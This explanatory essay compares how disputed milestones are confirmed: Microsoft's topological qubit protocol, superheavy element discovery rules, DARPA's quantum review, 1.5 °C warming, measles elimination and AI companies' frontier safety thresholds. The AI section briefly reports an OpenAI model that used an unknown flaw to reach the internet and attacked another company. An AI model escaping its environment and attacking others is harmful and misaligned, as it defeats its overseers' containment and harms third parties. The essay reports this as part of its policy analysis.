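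In its reply, printed with the comment, Microsoft acknowledged the voltage bug but said that the region it had measured still had a gap after the correction. It maintained that its answer to the reviewer was accurate for the range of the parity measurement. More broadly, it argued that the parity signal doesn't depend on the protocol, which had "served solely as a practical tuning tool", and that the regular pattern in the signal would disappear without a gap. The pattern also disappeared when the team cut the loop used for the measurement or injected stray particles. Legg thinks that using the parity signal as evidence for the gap reverses the original reasoning.

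Microsoft fairly points out that Legg offers no complete alternative explanation of the signal. But ordinary states can exist in a wire with a gap, so showing a gap doesn't establish that the wire is topological. The company has also given up its researchers' 2023 description of the protocol as giving "a binary answer to a binary question", namely whether a topological phase was present. If the protocol is only a tuning tool, passing it no longer counts as a milestone.

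The dispute has continued with newer hardware. In June 2026 Microsoft announced Majorana 2, which it says can keep its quantum state for an average of 20 seconds (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*). The title of Microsoft's own paper refers more narrowly to a 20-second "parity lifetime", the time before the electron count changes between even and odd. A working qubit needs more than a long parity lifetime, and physicists doubted that even the first chip had worked (Howlett, 2026, *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*).

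### The 1991 criteria for a new element

The heaviest elements don't occur in nature. Physicists make them by firing one nucleus at another, sometimes getting a single atom after months of work. From the 1960s, laboratories at Dubna in the Soviet Union and Berkeley in California both claimed to have discovered elements 104 and 105, and each side chose its own names. The Soviet scientists called element 104 kurchatovium, while the Americans called it rutherfordium.

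In 1986 the international unions of chemistry and physics, IUPAC and IUPAP, approved plans for a joint panel, the Transfermium Working Group. According to IUPAC's *Criteria that must be satisfied*, they decided not to appoint members from the countries of the main laboratories, which by then included West Germany. The panel had to write its criteria before applying them. By the time it did this work, between 1988 and 1991, laboratories had claimed elements up to 109 (Hofmann, 2019, *Criteria for New Element Discovery*). The panel therefore knew about the claims when it wrote the criteria, but it published the criteria before deciding who deserved credit.

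In the report, which Wapstra (1991) prepared for publication, the panel required an experiment to show "beyond reasonable doubt" that a nucleus with a new atomic number had existed for at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A nucleus needs roughly that long to acquire its electrons, without which it would have no chemistry. The atomic number, which is the number of protons, defines the element. The panel described several ways to establish it, such as measuring characteristic X-rays or following the nucleus as it decays into known ones. The panel wanted another laboratory to reproduce each discovery, preferably by a different technique, but did not strictly require this because the experiments were so difficult.

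Most claims to new elements depend on decay chains. Many heavy nuclei emit an alpha particle, which carries away two protons, so element 113 becomes element 111, then 109, and so on. If the chain reaches a known nucleus, which physicists recognize by its decay energy and lifetime, they can count back two protons at a time to the atomic number of the original nucleus. If every nucleus in the chain is new, they need other evidence, such as making the same nucleus from a different beam and target.

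In 1993 the panel divided the credit for discovering elements 104 and 105 between Dubna and Berkeley. Berkeley's scientists objected to the decision in print, and the argument over names went on until 1997.

### Element 113

A Russian-American team at Dubna was the first to report element 113. In 2003 it fired calcium, with 20 protons, at americium, with 95, to make element 115, which then decayed to element 113. Each decay chain ended when a nucleus of dubnium, element 105, split in two. Nobody had seen any of the nuclei in these chains before, so the team used chemistry to identify the dubnium.

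A second team, at the Japanese institute RIKEN, made element 113 directly by firing zinc (30 protons) at bismuth (83 protons). The team recorded one atom in July 2004 and another in April 2005. Each emitted four alpha particles and became dubnium-262, which then split. Some nuclei later in the decay chain were already known, but the team's measurements of them didn't match earlier ones well enough to remove all doubt.

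In 2011 a later joint working party of the two unions rejected both claims. It was not convinced that chemistry could reliably distinguish dubnium from its neighbour, element 104. It also found that RIKEN had too few atoms, some inconsistencies in the decay energies and no secure link to known nuclei.

RIKEN had already begun to strengthen that link. Its researchers had made bohrium-266, a nucleus from the middle of the decay chain, in a separate reaction. In August 2012 they recorded a third atom of element 113. This time the dubnium-262 emitted an alpha particle instead of splitting. It became lawrencium-258, which decayed to mendelevium-254. Physicists already knew these steps, so they could count back from element 101 through six alpha decays to element 113.

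That chain settled the matter. On 30 December 2015 the unions recognised the last four elements in the seventh row of the periodic table, and IUPAC's *Discovery and Assignment of Elements* stated that the claims met the 1991 criteria. RIKEN received credit for element 113. The Dubna team and its American partners received credit for elements 115 and 117 based on later work, which the working party accepted had also produced element 113.

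The Russian-American team may well have made element 113 first. In 2018 physicists at Berkeley measured the masses of nuclei from the same reaction, and the results agreed with the team's original assignments. But under the criteria, credit goes to the first convincing demonstration, which isn't necessarily the first sighting. A laboratory could know this in advance and plan for it, as RIKEN did when it set out to confirm the lower part of its decay chain.

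### The false claim to element 118

The working parties mostly judged published papers, and a paper can describe a convincing decay chain that never happened. In 1999 a Berkeley team announced that it had made element 118 by firing krypton (36 protons) at lead (82 protons). It reported three long chains of alpha decays. Laboratories in Germany, France and Japan repeated the reaction and found nothing.

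A failure to reproduce such a rare event doesn't prove that the first report was wrong, because the second laboratory may have been unlucky or run a less sensitive experiment. This resembles the experimenters' regress in the search for gravitational waves. After Berkeley's own repeat experiment also found nothing, members of the team avoided the regress by reanalysing the original detector records with different software. The three chains weren't there, and the laboratory withdrew the claim in 2001. An investigation concluded that one member of the team had fabricated the events, which he denied.

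The physicist had worked at GSI, the German laboratory in Darmstadt. GSI rechecked its old records and found two more false chains, in its claims to elements 110 and 112. Its other chains were sound, so it kept its claim to element 110, but element 112 needed more evidence. GSI had claimed element 112 in 1996, and *IUPAC–IUPAP Joint Working Party on Discovery of Elements* lists the working party's report on its discovery under 2009.

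A panel with only a published table of energies and times can check whether the numbers are consistent, but not whether the detector recorded them. Similarly, Legg could assess Microsoft's gap only because the company had deposited the underlying measurements. The *Nature* paper showed only the protocol's maps.

### Revising the element criteria

The unions reviewed the 1991 criteria in 2017, once every element in the first seven rows of the table had a name. Experimental methods had changed, and some of the old criteria no longer suited them. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues published a provisional revision, *On the discovery of new elements* (2018). The unions then took comments for five months before accepting the final version, *On the discovery of new elements* (2020).

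The group that wrote the revision was less independent than the first panel. Chemistry World's *Why the rules are changing in the search for superheavies* reported that five of its six members came from laboratories that had discovered elements. Those laboratories know the experiments best, but they are also likely to claim the next element. The group concluded that a first experiment rarely identifies a new element with complete certainty. That is realistic, but it also suits laboratories that would rather not wait years for recognition. The open comment period was a partial safeguard, as was the timing, because all claims to elements up to 118 had been settled.

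### DARPA's confidential review

DARPA launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost. This goal is much more demanding than beating a classical computer at random circuit sampling, but it is imprecise, because the value depends on which problems customers want to solve and how well classical computers could solve them. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that for most proposed uses nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best classical alternative.

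DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) describes a review in three stages. In Stage A, which lasts about six months, a company writes a report on its design and a government team assesses whether the design is plausible. Stage B lasts about a year and examines the research plan, its risks and the prototypes that could reduce them. In Stage C, which should take about three years, the government team tests components and prototypes to determine whether the full machine could be built and would work. A company can receive up to $1 million in Stage A, $15 million in Stage B and $300 million in Stage C. The Stage C payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing the computer.

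Companies first have to persuade DARPA to admit them. In the original round, they submitted written summaries and gave day-long presentations to American quantum experts, according to DARPA (2025). The Quantum Insider's *DARPA's 'Landscape Scan' Identifies Companies Targeting Industrially Useful Quantum Computers* (2025) reported that DARPA had selected 18 companies for Stage A. That November, Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025) reported that the first companies had advanced to Stage B.

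Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage through an earlier pilot programme, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. *DARPA Adds 4 Companies to QBI's Final Stage* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them in October 2026. DARPA's list of 8 October had six companies in Stage C, seven in Stage B and two, Google and Quandela, in Stage A.

DARPA publishes little beyond each company's name, type of hardware and stage. It treats the companies' submissions as commercially sensitive and plans to share its conclusions with other US government agencies. A company that has finished one stage disappears from DARPA's public list until it signs a contract for the next, so its absence may mean that it failed, withdrew or is still negotiating.

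This secrecy lets companies show the reviewers designs and unpublished results that they would never give to a rival. DARPA bars contractors who help with its evaluations from doing research it sponsors, which reduces conflicts of interest. But outsiders learn only that a company has advanced, and companies present this as an endorsement. IonQ's chief executive called its selection "a significant vote of confidence", and IBM's research director said that it "validates the strength" of the company's path.

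When *Nature* published Legg's comment, Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, replied that DARPA had moved the company to the final phase after experts evaluated its public and proprietary results. Howlett (2026), in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, quoted this reply alongside Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, who said that the 2025 paper probably needed to be retracted. DARPA's reviewers may have seen stronger evidence than Legg did, but nobody outside the process knows whether they examined the disputed gap or what they concluded about it. Entry to the final phase means that DARPA considers the design worth testing, and it could think so while having serious doubts about one paper.

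DARPA has published one overall judgement, that at least one company is more likely than not to build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. Its reason is that different companies face different obstacles. The estimate doesn't require much confidence in any single company. If each of the six companies in Stage C had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be slightly over 50%.

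### Who can change the standard

| | Microsoft's protocol | Element working parties | DARPA's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day for each detailed measurement | Eleven years from RIKEN's first atom to recognition | About four and a half years for all three stages |
| Openness | Data and analysis code are public | Criteria and reasons are public | Names and stages are public, but findings are not |
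| Independence | The company designs, calibrates and runs the test | The unions choose the judges | Government experts judge companies that DARPA helps to fund |
| Changes to the standard | The company changed its definitions between papers | The unions revised the criteria after public comment | Outsiders can't see how DARPA applies its definition |

Microsoft's test has the most precise rules, yet it led to the most confusion about what a pass meant. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is vaguer, but the same wording applied to claims for more than 25 years, and neither RIKEN nor Dubna could change it to suit its own data. Who controls a standard therefore seems to matter more than how exactly it is written. The same applies to any panel that judges AI thresholds.

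Precision is still useful if it covers the choices that can change the result. Microsoft fixed the 5% threshold but not the range of data the software uses to calculate it. A fuller protocol would have set a rule for that range, defined a correct answer and required every run to be reported. An outside group could then have run the test without judging which of the company's choices were reasonable.

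Microsoft deserves credit for releasing the code and data that Legg used against its protocol, because this openness made the protocol's faults easier to find. DARPA's reviewers could discover a similar error without the public hearing of it. DARPA could reduce this problem by publishing the questions its reviewers answered about each company and whether the answers were favourable, which wouldn't reveal anyone's designs. Readers would then know whether Nayak's reply addresses Legg's objection.

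## Warming and measles milestones that take time to confirm

RIKEN needed eight years to collect three atoms of element 113 because its reaction so rarely succeeded. Other milestones are slow to confirm because they are defined over a period, so a single reading isn't enough. Scientists usually use a twenty-year average to judge whether the planet has warmed by 1.5 °C, and a country loses its measles elimination status once one chain of infection has continued for twelve months. In both cases, governments may need to act before anyone can confirm the result.

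### A limit without a measuring rule

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but they didn't fully specify how to measure that warming. Eight years later, there was still no formally agreed way to define the current level of warming, according to the University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming*. Scientists have used conventions instead.

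The usual baseline for warming is the average temperature from 1850 to 1900, the earliest period with reasonably broad thermometer records. "Pre-industrial" could also mean an earlier period. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나* that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, measures the rise in carbon dioxide from 1750 but the rise in temperature from 1850–1900. An error of 0.05 °C in the baseline would shift every later estimate of warming by the same amount.

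The other convention is to average over twenty years, because temperatures vary naturally from year to year. During an El Niño, for example, the Pacific releases stored heat and temporarily warms the planet. The table compares recent single-year readings from WMO with those from Copernicus, the European Union's climate service.

| Year | WMO | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.46 °C | 1.48 °C |
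| 2024 | 1.55 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 2025 | 1.43 °C | 1.47 °C |
| 2026 | 1.47 °C (January to September) | Above 1.5 °C (forecast for the full year) |

WMO's estimate for 2024 has an uncertainty of 0.13 °C either way, which gives a range of 1.42 to 1.68 °C, so even the claim that one year passed 1.5 °C is only probable. The Copernicus readings up to 2025 come from Scientific American. In November 2026 Copernicus considered it "virtually certain" that 2026 would be the second calendar year above 1.5 °C, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). WMO's lower figure, from its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), leaves out the last three months of the year, when WMO expected El Niño to reach record strength.

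Estimates of long-term warming are lower and go out of date quickly. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, governments formally noted warming of "about 1.1 °C". Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Approaching 1.5°C* that this was the average for 2011–2020, so it was already old when governments adopted it. WMO's readings for 2023 to 2025 average 1.48 °C, but three years are too few to smooth out the effects of El Niño.

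### Why the average confirms a crossing ten years late

A twenty-year average describes the middle of its period. Suppose warming rises by exactly 0.02 °C a year and passes 1.5 °C at the end of 2030, so that 2030 averages 1.49 °C and 2031 averages 1.51 °C.

| Years in the average | Result | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2030, all observed | 1.30 °C | End of 2030 |
| 2021–2040, all observed | 1.50 °C | End of 2040 |
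| 2021–2030 observed, 2031–2040 forecast | 1.50 °C if the forecast is right | End of 2030 |

When the crossing happens, the latest complete average is only 1.30 °C because it is centred on 2020. The average centred on the crossing needs another ten years of data. Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, warned that waiting for that data would create "a decade of otherwise preventable delay", according to the University of Exeter.

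In 2023 Betts and his colleagues proposed the method in the table's last row, which combines observations of the past ten years with forecasts for the next ten. In the example, the observed half averages 1.40 °C and the forecast half 1.60 °C. The forecasts make up half of the result, so if they are 0.1 °C too low, the combined average is only 0.05 °C too low. With warming of 0.02 °C a year, scientists would recognise the crossing about two and a half years late instead of ten.

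The proposal has the same weakness as the "equivalent" fusion gains that researchers calculated for fuel they hadn't used, because part of the result is a prediction. A government that disliked the answer could dispute the forecast, and a large volcanic eruption or unexpectedly fast emissions cuts could make it wrong. But scientists can test this kind of indicator on past warming. In a supplement to their proposal, Betts and colleagues compared the years in which different indicators passed 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 °C. Scientists can also replace each forecast with an observation as the years go by, which will eventually reveal any error. The combined average is therefore a good provisional measure, provided that people describe it as provisional.

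### What one hot year can show

Two papers published in February 2025 examined whether a single hot year could serve as an earlier sign. In the first, *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within*, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler found that the first year above 1.5 °C should fall within the first twenty-year period that averages 1.5 °C, unless countries cut emissions very stringently. They reason that because the planet is warming steadily, a single year is very unlikely to be hotter than the average of the coming decades. The science magazine Eos puts the probability that the world has entered this period at over 99%.

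Long-term warming reaches 1.5 °C at the midpoint of the period, not at its start, as The Independent explained. If 2024 was the last year of the period, the midpoint was at the end of 2014. If it was the first, the midpoint will be at the end of 2033, so the finding allows for a crossing almost a decade after 2024. The finding is also partly a prediction about emissions policy, because Bevacqua and colleagues say that very stringent cuts soon after the first hot year could substantially reduce the risk of passing the long-term limit.

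In the second paper, *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach* (2025), Alex Cannon of Canada's environment ministry makes the bolder claim that the world may already have crossed the 1.5 °C limit. June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at or above 1.5 °C. Cannon looked for similar runs in climate model simulations and found that simulated long-term warming had usually passed 1.5 °C well before such a run occurred. But Eos reports a 76% likelihood, under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, that a run like this falls within the twenty-year crossing period, which leaves a 24% chance that it doesn't. The result also depends on how well the models reproduce natural swings in temperature. If real swings are larger than simulated ones, a hot year is weaker evidence of long-term warming than the simulations suggest.

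A preprint, *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*, suggests waiting for more than one hot year. It estimates that, under current emissions policies, the first year above 1.5 °C could come up to 12 years before the long-term crossing. Three such years would make it 90% to 100% likely that human-induced warming had reached 1.5 °C. By Copernicus's count, 2026 will be the second such year. A third could follow soon, since WMO expects El Niño to raise the risk of extreme heat well into 2027. However, a record El Niño would also make 2027 less typical of the long-term trend.

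### What ends measles elimination

Public health officials say a country has eliminated measles when endemic transmission, meaning sustained spread within the country, has stopped for at least twelve months. The country can still have cases and outbreaks when travellers bring the virus in. Elimination ends when one chain of infection, with the same genotype and lineage (a type and subtype of the virus), continues unbroken for at least twelve months.

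The rule depends on how long a chain of transmission lasts, not on how many people fall ill. A country loses its elimination status after a single thirteen-month outbreak but keeps it after two unrelated seven-month outbreaks in a row, even if those two infected more people. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether a country can stop the virus after it arrives. Officials therefore have to establish whether apparently separate outbreaks belong to the same chain.

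In the Americas, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the World Health Organization's regional office, appoints an independent commission of experts to judge this. The commission reviews each country's evidence and makes a recommendation to PAHO's director, who makes the final decision. According to PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, countries face no formal penalty for losing their status. To regain it, they must interrupt endemic transmission for at least twelve months and show that their vaccination and surveillance are good enough. This can take much longer than twelve months. Brazil had its last endemic case in June 2022 but didn't regain its status until November 2024.

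### Whether Texas and Utah were one chain

Measles began to spread in West Texas in January 2025. That outbreak seemed to end in July, but by then cases had appeared in Utah, where the virus was still circulating in May 2026. If the virus had reached Utah from Texas, the chain of transmission had lasted about sixteen months, but if an infected traveller had started the Utah outbreak separately in June 2025, it had lasted only about eleven.

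The usual laboratory test covers a short section of the virus's genes. It showed the same strain in both states, but that strain was also circulating in Canada and Mexico, so it could have entered the United States several times. Scientists therefore read the whole genome, about 16,000 genetic letters. As the virus spreads, it picks up small copying errors and carries them into later patients. KFF Health News compared these changes to a clock that shows how much time has passed between outbreaks.

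ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, analysed more than 1,800 measles genomes. A virus collected in Texas in May 2025 had five mutations that weren't in a sample from the first days of the outbreak, and the same five turned up in Utah in June. By May 2026, a Utah virus differed from the original Texas virus by only 12 genetic letters. None of the more than 400 published Canadian genomes belonged to this branch of the virus's family tree.

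The match shows that the viruses were closely related, but not where the virus traveled between one patient and the next. One person could have carried it from Texas to Mexico, and another from Mexico to Utah. ProPublica couldn't check this because nobody had published whole genomes from Mexico or from Ontario, which also had a large outbreak.

Contact tracing can sometimes fill such a gap by establishing where patients travelled and whom they met. Utah's investigators found that their first confirmed patient couldn't have caught measles in another state or country, but they never identified the source. A federal investigator heard reports of other people with rashes who had declined testing. Across the region, PAHO (2026) classified 20% of confirmed cases in 2025 as having an unknown source.

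If the commission required proof of every link between cases, a country could keep its elimination status by tracing its cases poorly. The commission considers field investigations and the quality of surveillance along with the genetic evidence. According to ProPublica, the United States needed to make a strong case that the spread had not been continuous. Placing the burden of proof on the country is sensible because its officials have the best access to the evidence.

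### The rulings on Canada and the United States

Canada's status was decided quickly. Its outbreak began in New Brunswick in October 2024 and spread to other provinces, with more than 5,000 confirmed cases. The commission met from 4 to 7 November 2025 and concluded that the virus had circulated for at least twelve months. On 10 November, PAHO (2025) announced that Canada had lost its measles elimination status. The Americas lost theirs too, because endemic spread in one country ends elimination for the whole region.

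The ruling on the United States took longer. PAHO counted the twelve months from 20 January 2025, so they ended in January 2026. The commission planned to review the United States and Mexico that April, but American officials asked for more time to study how the virus had spread. PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) moved both reviews to the commission's annual meeting in November, after the US midterm elections, citing the regular meeting schedule and the unfinished American genome analysis.

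On 17 November 2026 PAHO announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the commission had found that the same genotype and lineage had circulated in each country without interruption for at least twelve months. The ruling on the United States came almost ten months after the twelve-month mark. PAHO's rules allow the commission to meet later but not to move the date from which it counts the twelve months, so the delay gave the United States more time to prepare its evidence but not to stop the outbreak.

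By then Canada had interrupted the outbreak that led to the loss of its measles-elimination status, according to PAHO's director in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). To regain the status, Canada still had to show that endemic transmission had stopped for a full year. A country's official status can therefore lag behind both the return of endemic transmission and its end.

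### Early signals and confirmed levels

A longer measuring period makes a false alarm less likely, but it delays the answer. Measles officials avoid much of this problem by responding before a ruling. PAHO expects countries to investigate suspected cases quickly and send out vaccination teams during an outbreak. The ten-month delay would have been far more harmful if vaccination had depended on the ruling.

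Governments could treat warming similarly by agreeing on two levels of evidence. The first year above 1.5 °C in a named dataset could be the early signal, while confirmation would still require the twenty-year average. In the years between, the combined average proposed by Betts and colleagues would give a running estimate. The early signal should lead to measures that are useful even if it proves premature, such as preparing for more extreme heat and reviewing emissions targets. Measures that are more costly or harder to reverse need stronger evidence, but they shouldn't always wait for full confirmation, because emissions cuts can't prevent a crossing that has already happened.

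The two levels need different names, or people will announce the early signal as if it were the confirmed result, as Livermore did with "breakeven". Each level also needs its own standard of evidence, especially where one rule covers both present facts and forecasts, as in an AI threshold that applies to whatever a company "observes or expects". Finally, there should be a rule for withdrawing an early signal. Without one, officials may hesitate to issue a warning they can't take back, and early signals will come almost as slowly as confirmed results.

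## How AI thresholds are written in company frameworks and in law

AI developers have no shared definition of a dangerous capability, unlike health officials, who judge measles elimination by the same definition in every country. Each company writes its own definition in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The European Union and California have also passed laws covering the most powerful models, which both laws identify by the amount of computation used in training. Both laws leave most of the work of defining dangerous capabilities to the companies.

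### Three frameworks side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table summarizes their main thresholds.

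| Company and domain | Threshold in brief | Comparator | Evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None stated | Argument in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Current "ASL-3" protections or better |
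| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | A team with only the best AI models of 2023 | As above | As above | ASL-3 protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | None stated | As above | As above | Published account of capabilities, behaviour and monitoring |
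| Anthropic: automated research | Could replace all its research staff, or AI progress doubles | Staff costs, or earlier and expected progress | As above | As above | Ambitious security projects, full logging of AI development, outside review of heavily redacted reports |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Proxy scores and judgement | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
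| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks | None stated | As above | As above | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | As above | As above | Security controls |
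| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Pace of progress in 2024 | As above | As above | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gives people with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Harm expected without the model | Early-warning tests and judgement | Internal governance bodies | Security measures, and review of a safety case before release |
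| Google DeepMind: AI research | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or fully automates a Google research team at similar cost | Historical progress, or the team's cost | As above | As above | As above, and review before large-scale internal use |

ASL-3 protections include software that blocks dangerous requests, access controls and measures against theft of the model. OpenAI's High level is for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Its Critical level is for capabilities that open an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

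Several of the comparators have fixed dates. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools of 2021, before there were capable chatbots. If it compared each new model with the AI already on the market, small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any one model seeming to add much. Quantum researchers can't fix a date for their comparator. But a fixed date makes some estimates harder. OpenAI's researchers no longer work as they did in 2024, so the company has to estimate what they would now achieve without newer AI tools.

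Similar-sounding thresholds can also differ widely. OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. As an example, OpenAI says the step from its model o1 to its model o3 would have to take four weeks instead of about twenty. A company that tripled its rate of progress would therefore meet the speed condition in Anthropic's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's.

The companies judge themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which senior leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have the final say on most risk assessments. They need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already pose.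 Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has cut so much from the public report that readers can't assess its conclusions. The trust can also request one.

The effect of a duty to halt development depends heavily on who writes the rules. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of a separate security incident. Some Astra training continued under stricter security rules. OpenAI formally designated the model Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and announced its release two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).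 The prospect of a Critical finding helped to slow the work, but OpenAI writes the standard that allows it to continue, and in August it promised to revise the framework.

### Words, scores, computation and speed

Most company thresholds describe a capability in words. A phrase such as "helps a novice make a weapon" describes the feared harm directly, which a test score doesn't. But words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" are imprecise. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ...", but doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)

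That vagueness mattered in July 2026, after an OpenAI model used an unknown flaw to reach the internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted one person who thought a Critical finding might require a more severe exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. They disagreed about what the definition meant, as physicists did over ignition in 2021.

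OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for scores on automated proxy tests. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may clear it without further work. If it exceeds one, it may have reached the capability, and the group can decide on the available evidence or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. This suits a company that releases models often. But a low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse requests and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that outsiders can't check the thresholds because the framework doesn't give details of the tests.

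Some thresholds are based on the rate of AI progress, which matters whatever the benchmarks show. If new generations of models start to arrive five times as fast, the change is clear without a proxy test. But the company must still show that AI caused it, and by then the acceleration is already under way. OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which counts whether the company observes it or only expects it.

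Training computation is the easiest of the four to measure, because a developer can count or estimate the arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a time, Anthropic used it to schedule tests for dangerous capabilities. From October 2024 it reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic still relied on tests and judgement to decide whether a model had dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers have also used computation to decide when a model needs closer attention.

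### The compute triggers in Europe and California

Under the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶. A common way to estimate the total is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough to trigger the European presumption but is about a third of the Californian figure.

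A company whose model reaches the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The provider of a designated model must test it, including with simulated attacks. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice sets out these duties in more detail.

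SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, but the state doesn't supply the thresholds, so the company's own wording takes on legal force.

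A training threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations is precise, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model reason for longer before it answers, which doesn't add to the model's training total. OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. Like fusion gain, a compute threshold also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. California counts the original training and later fine-tuning, but not the computation used to run the model.

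Lawmakers had good reasons to use a computation threshold. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so it can prepare, whereas capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Computation on this scale is expensive, which keeps most small companies outside the rules. Regulators can also decide whom the law covers without first settling what "meaningful help" means. The EU Act's preamble describes computation as only one approximation of capability, and the Commission can change the figure. California has told its technology department to review the definitions in the state's law every year.

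A compute threshold is a sensible way to decide whose models need examination. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different risks, so it would be a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs, and neither law decides that by compute alone.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's policy originally consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would apply the matching AI Safety Level, a set of required safeguards. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

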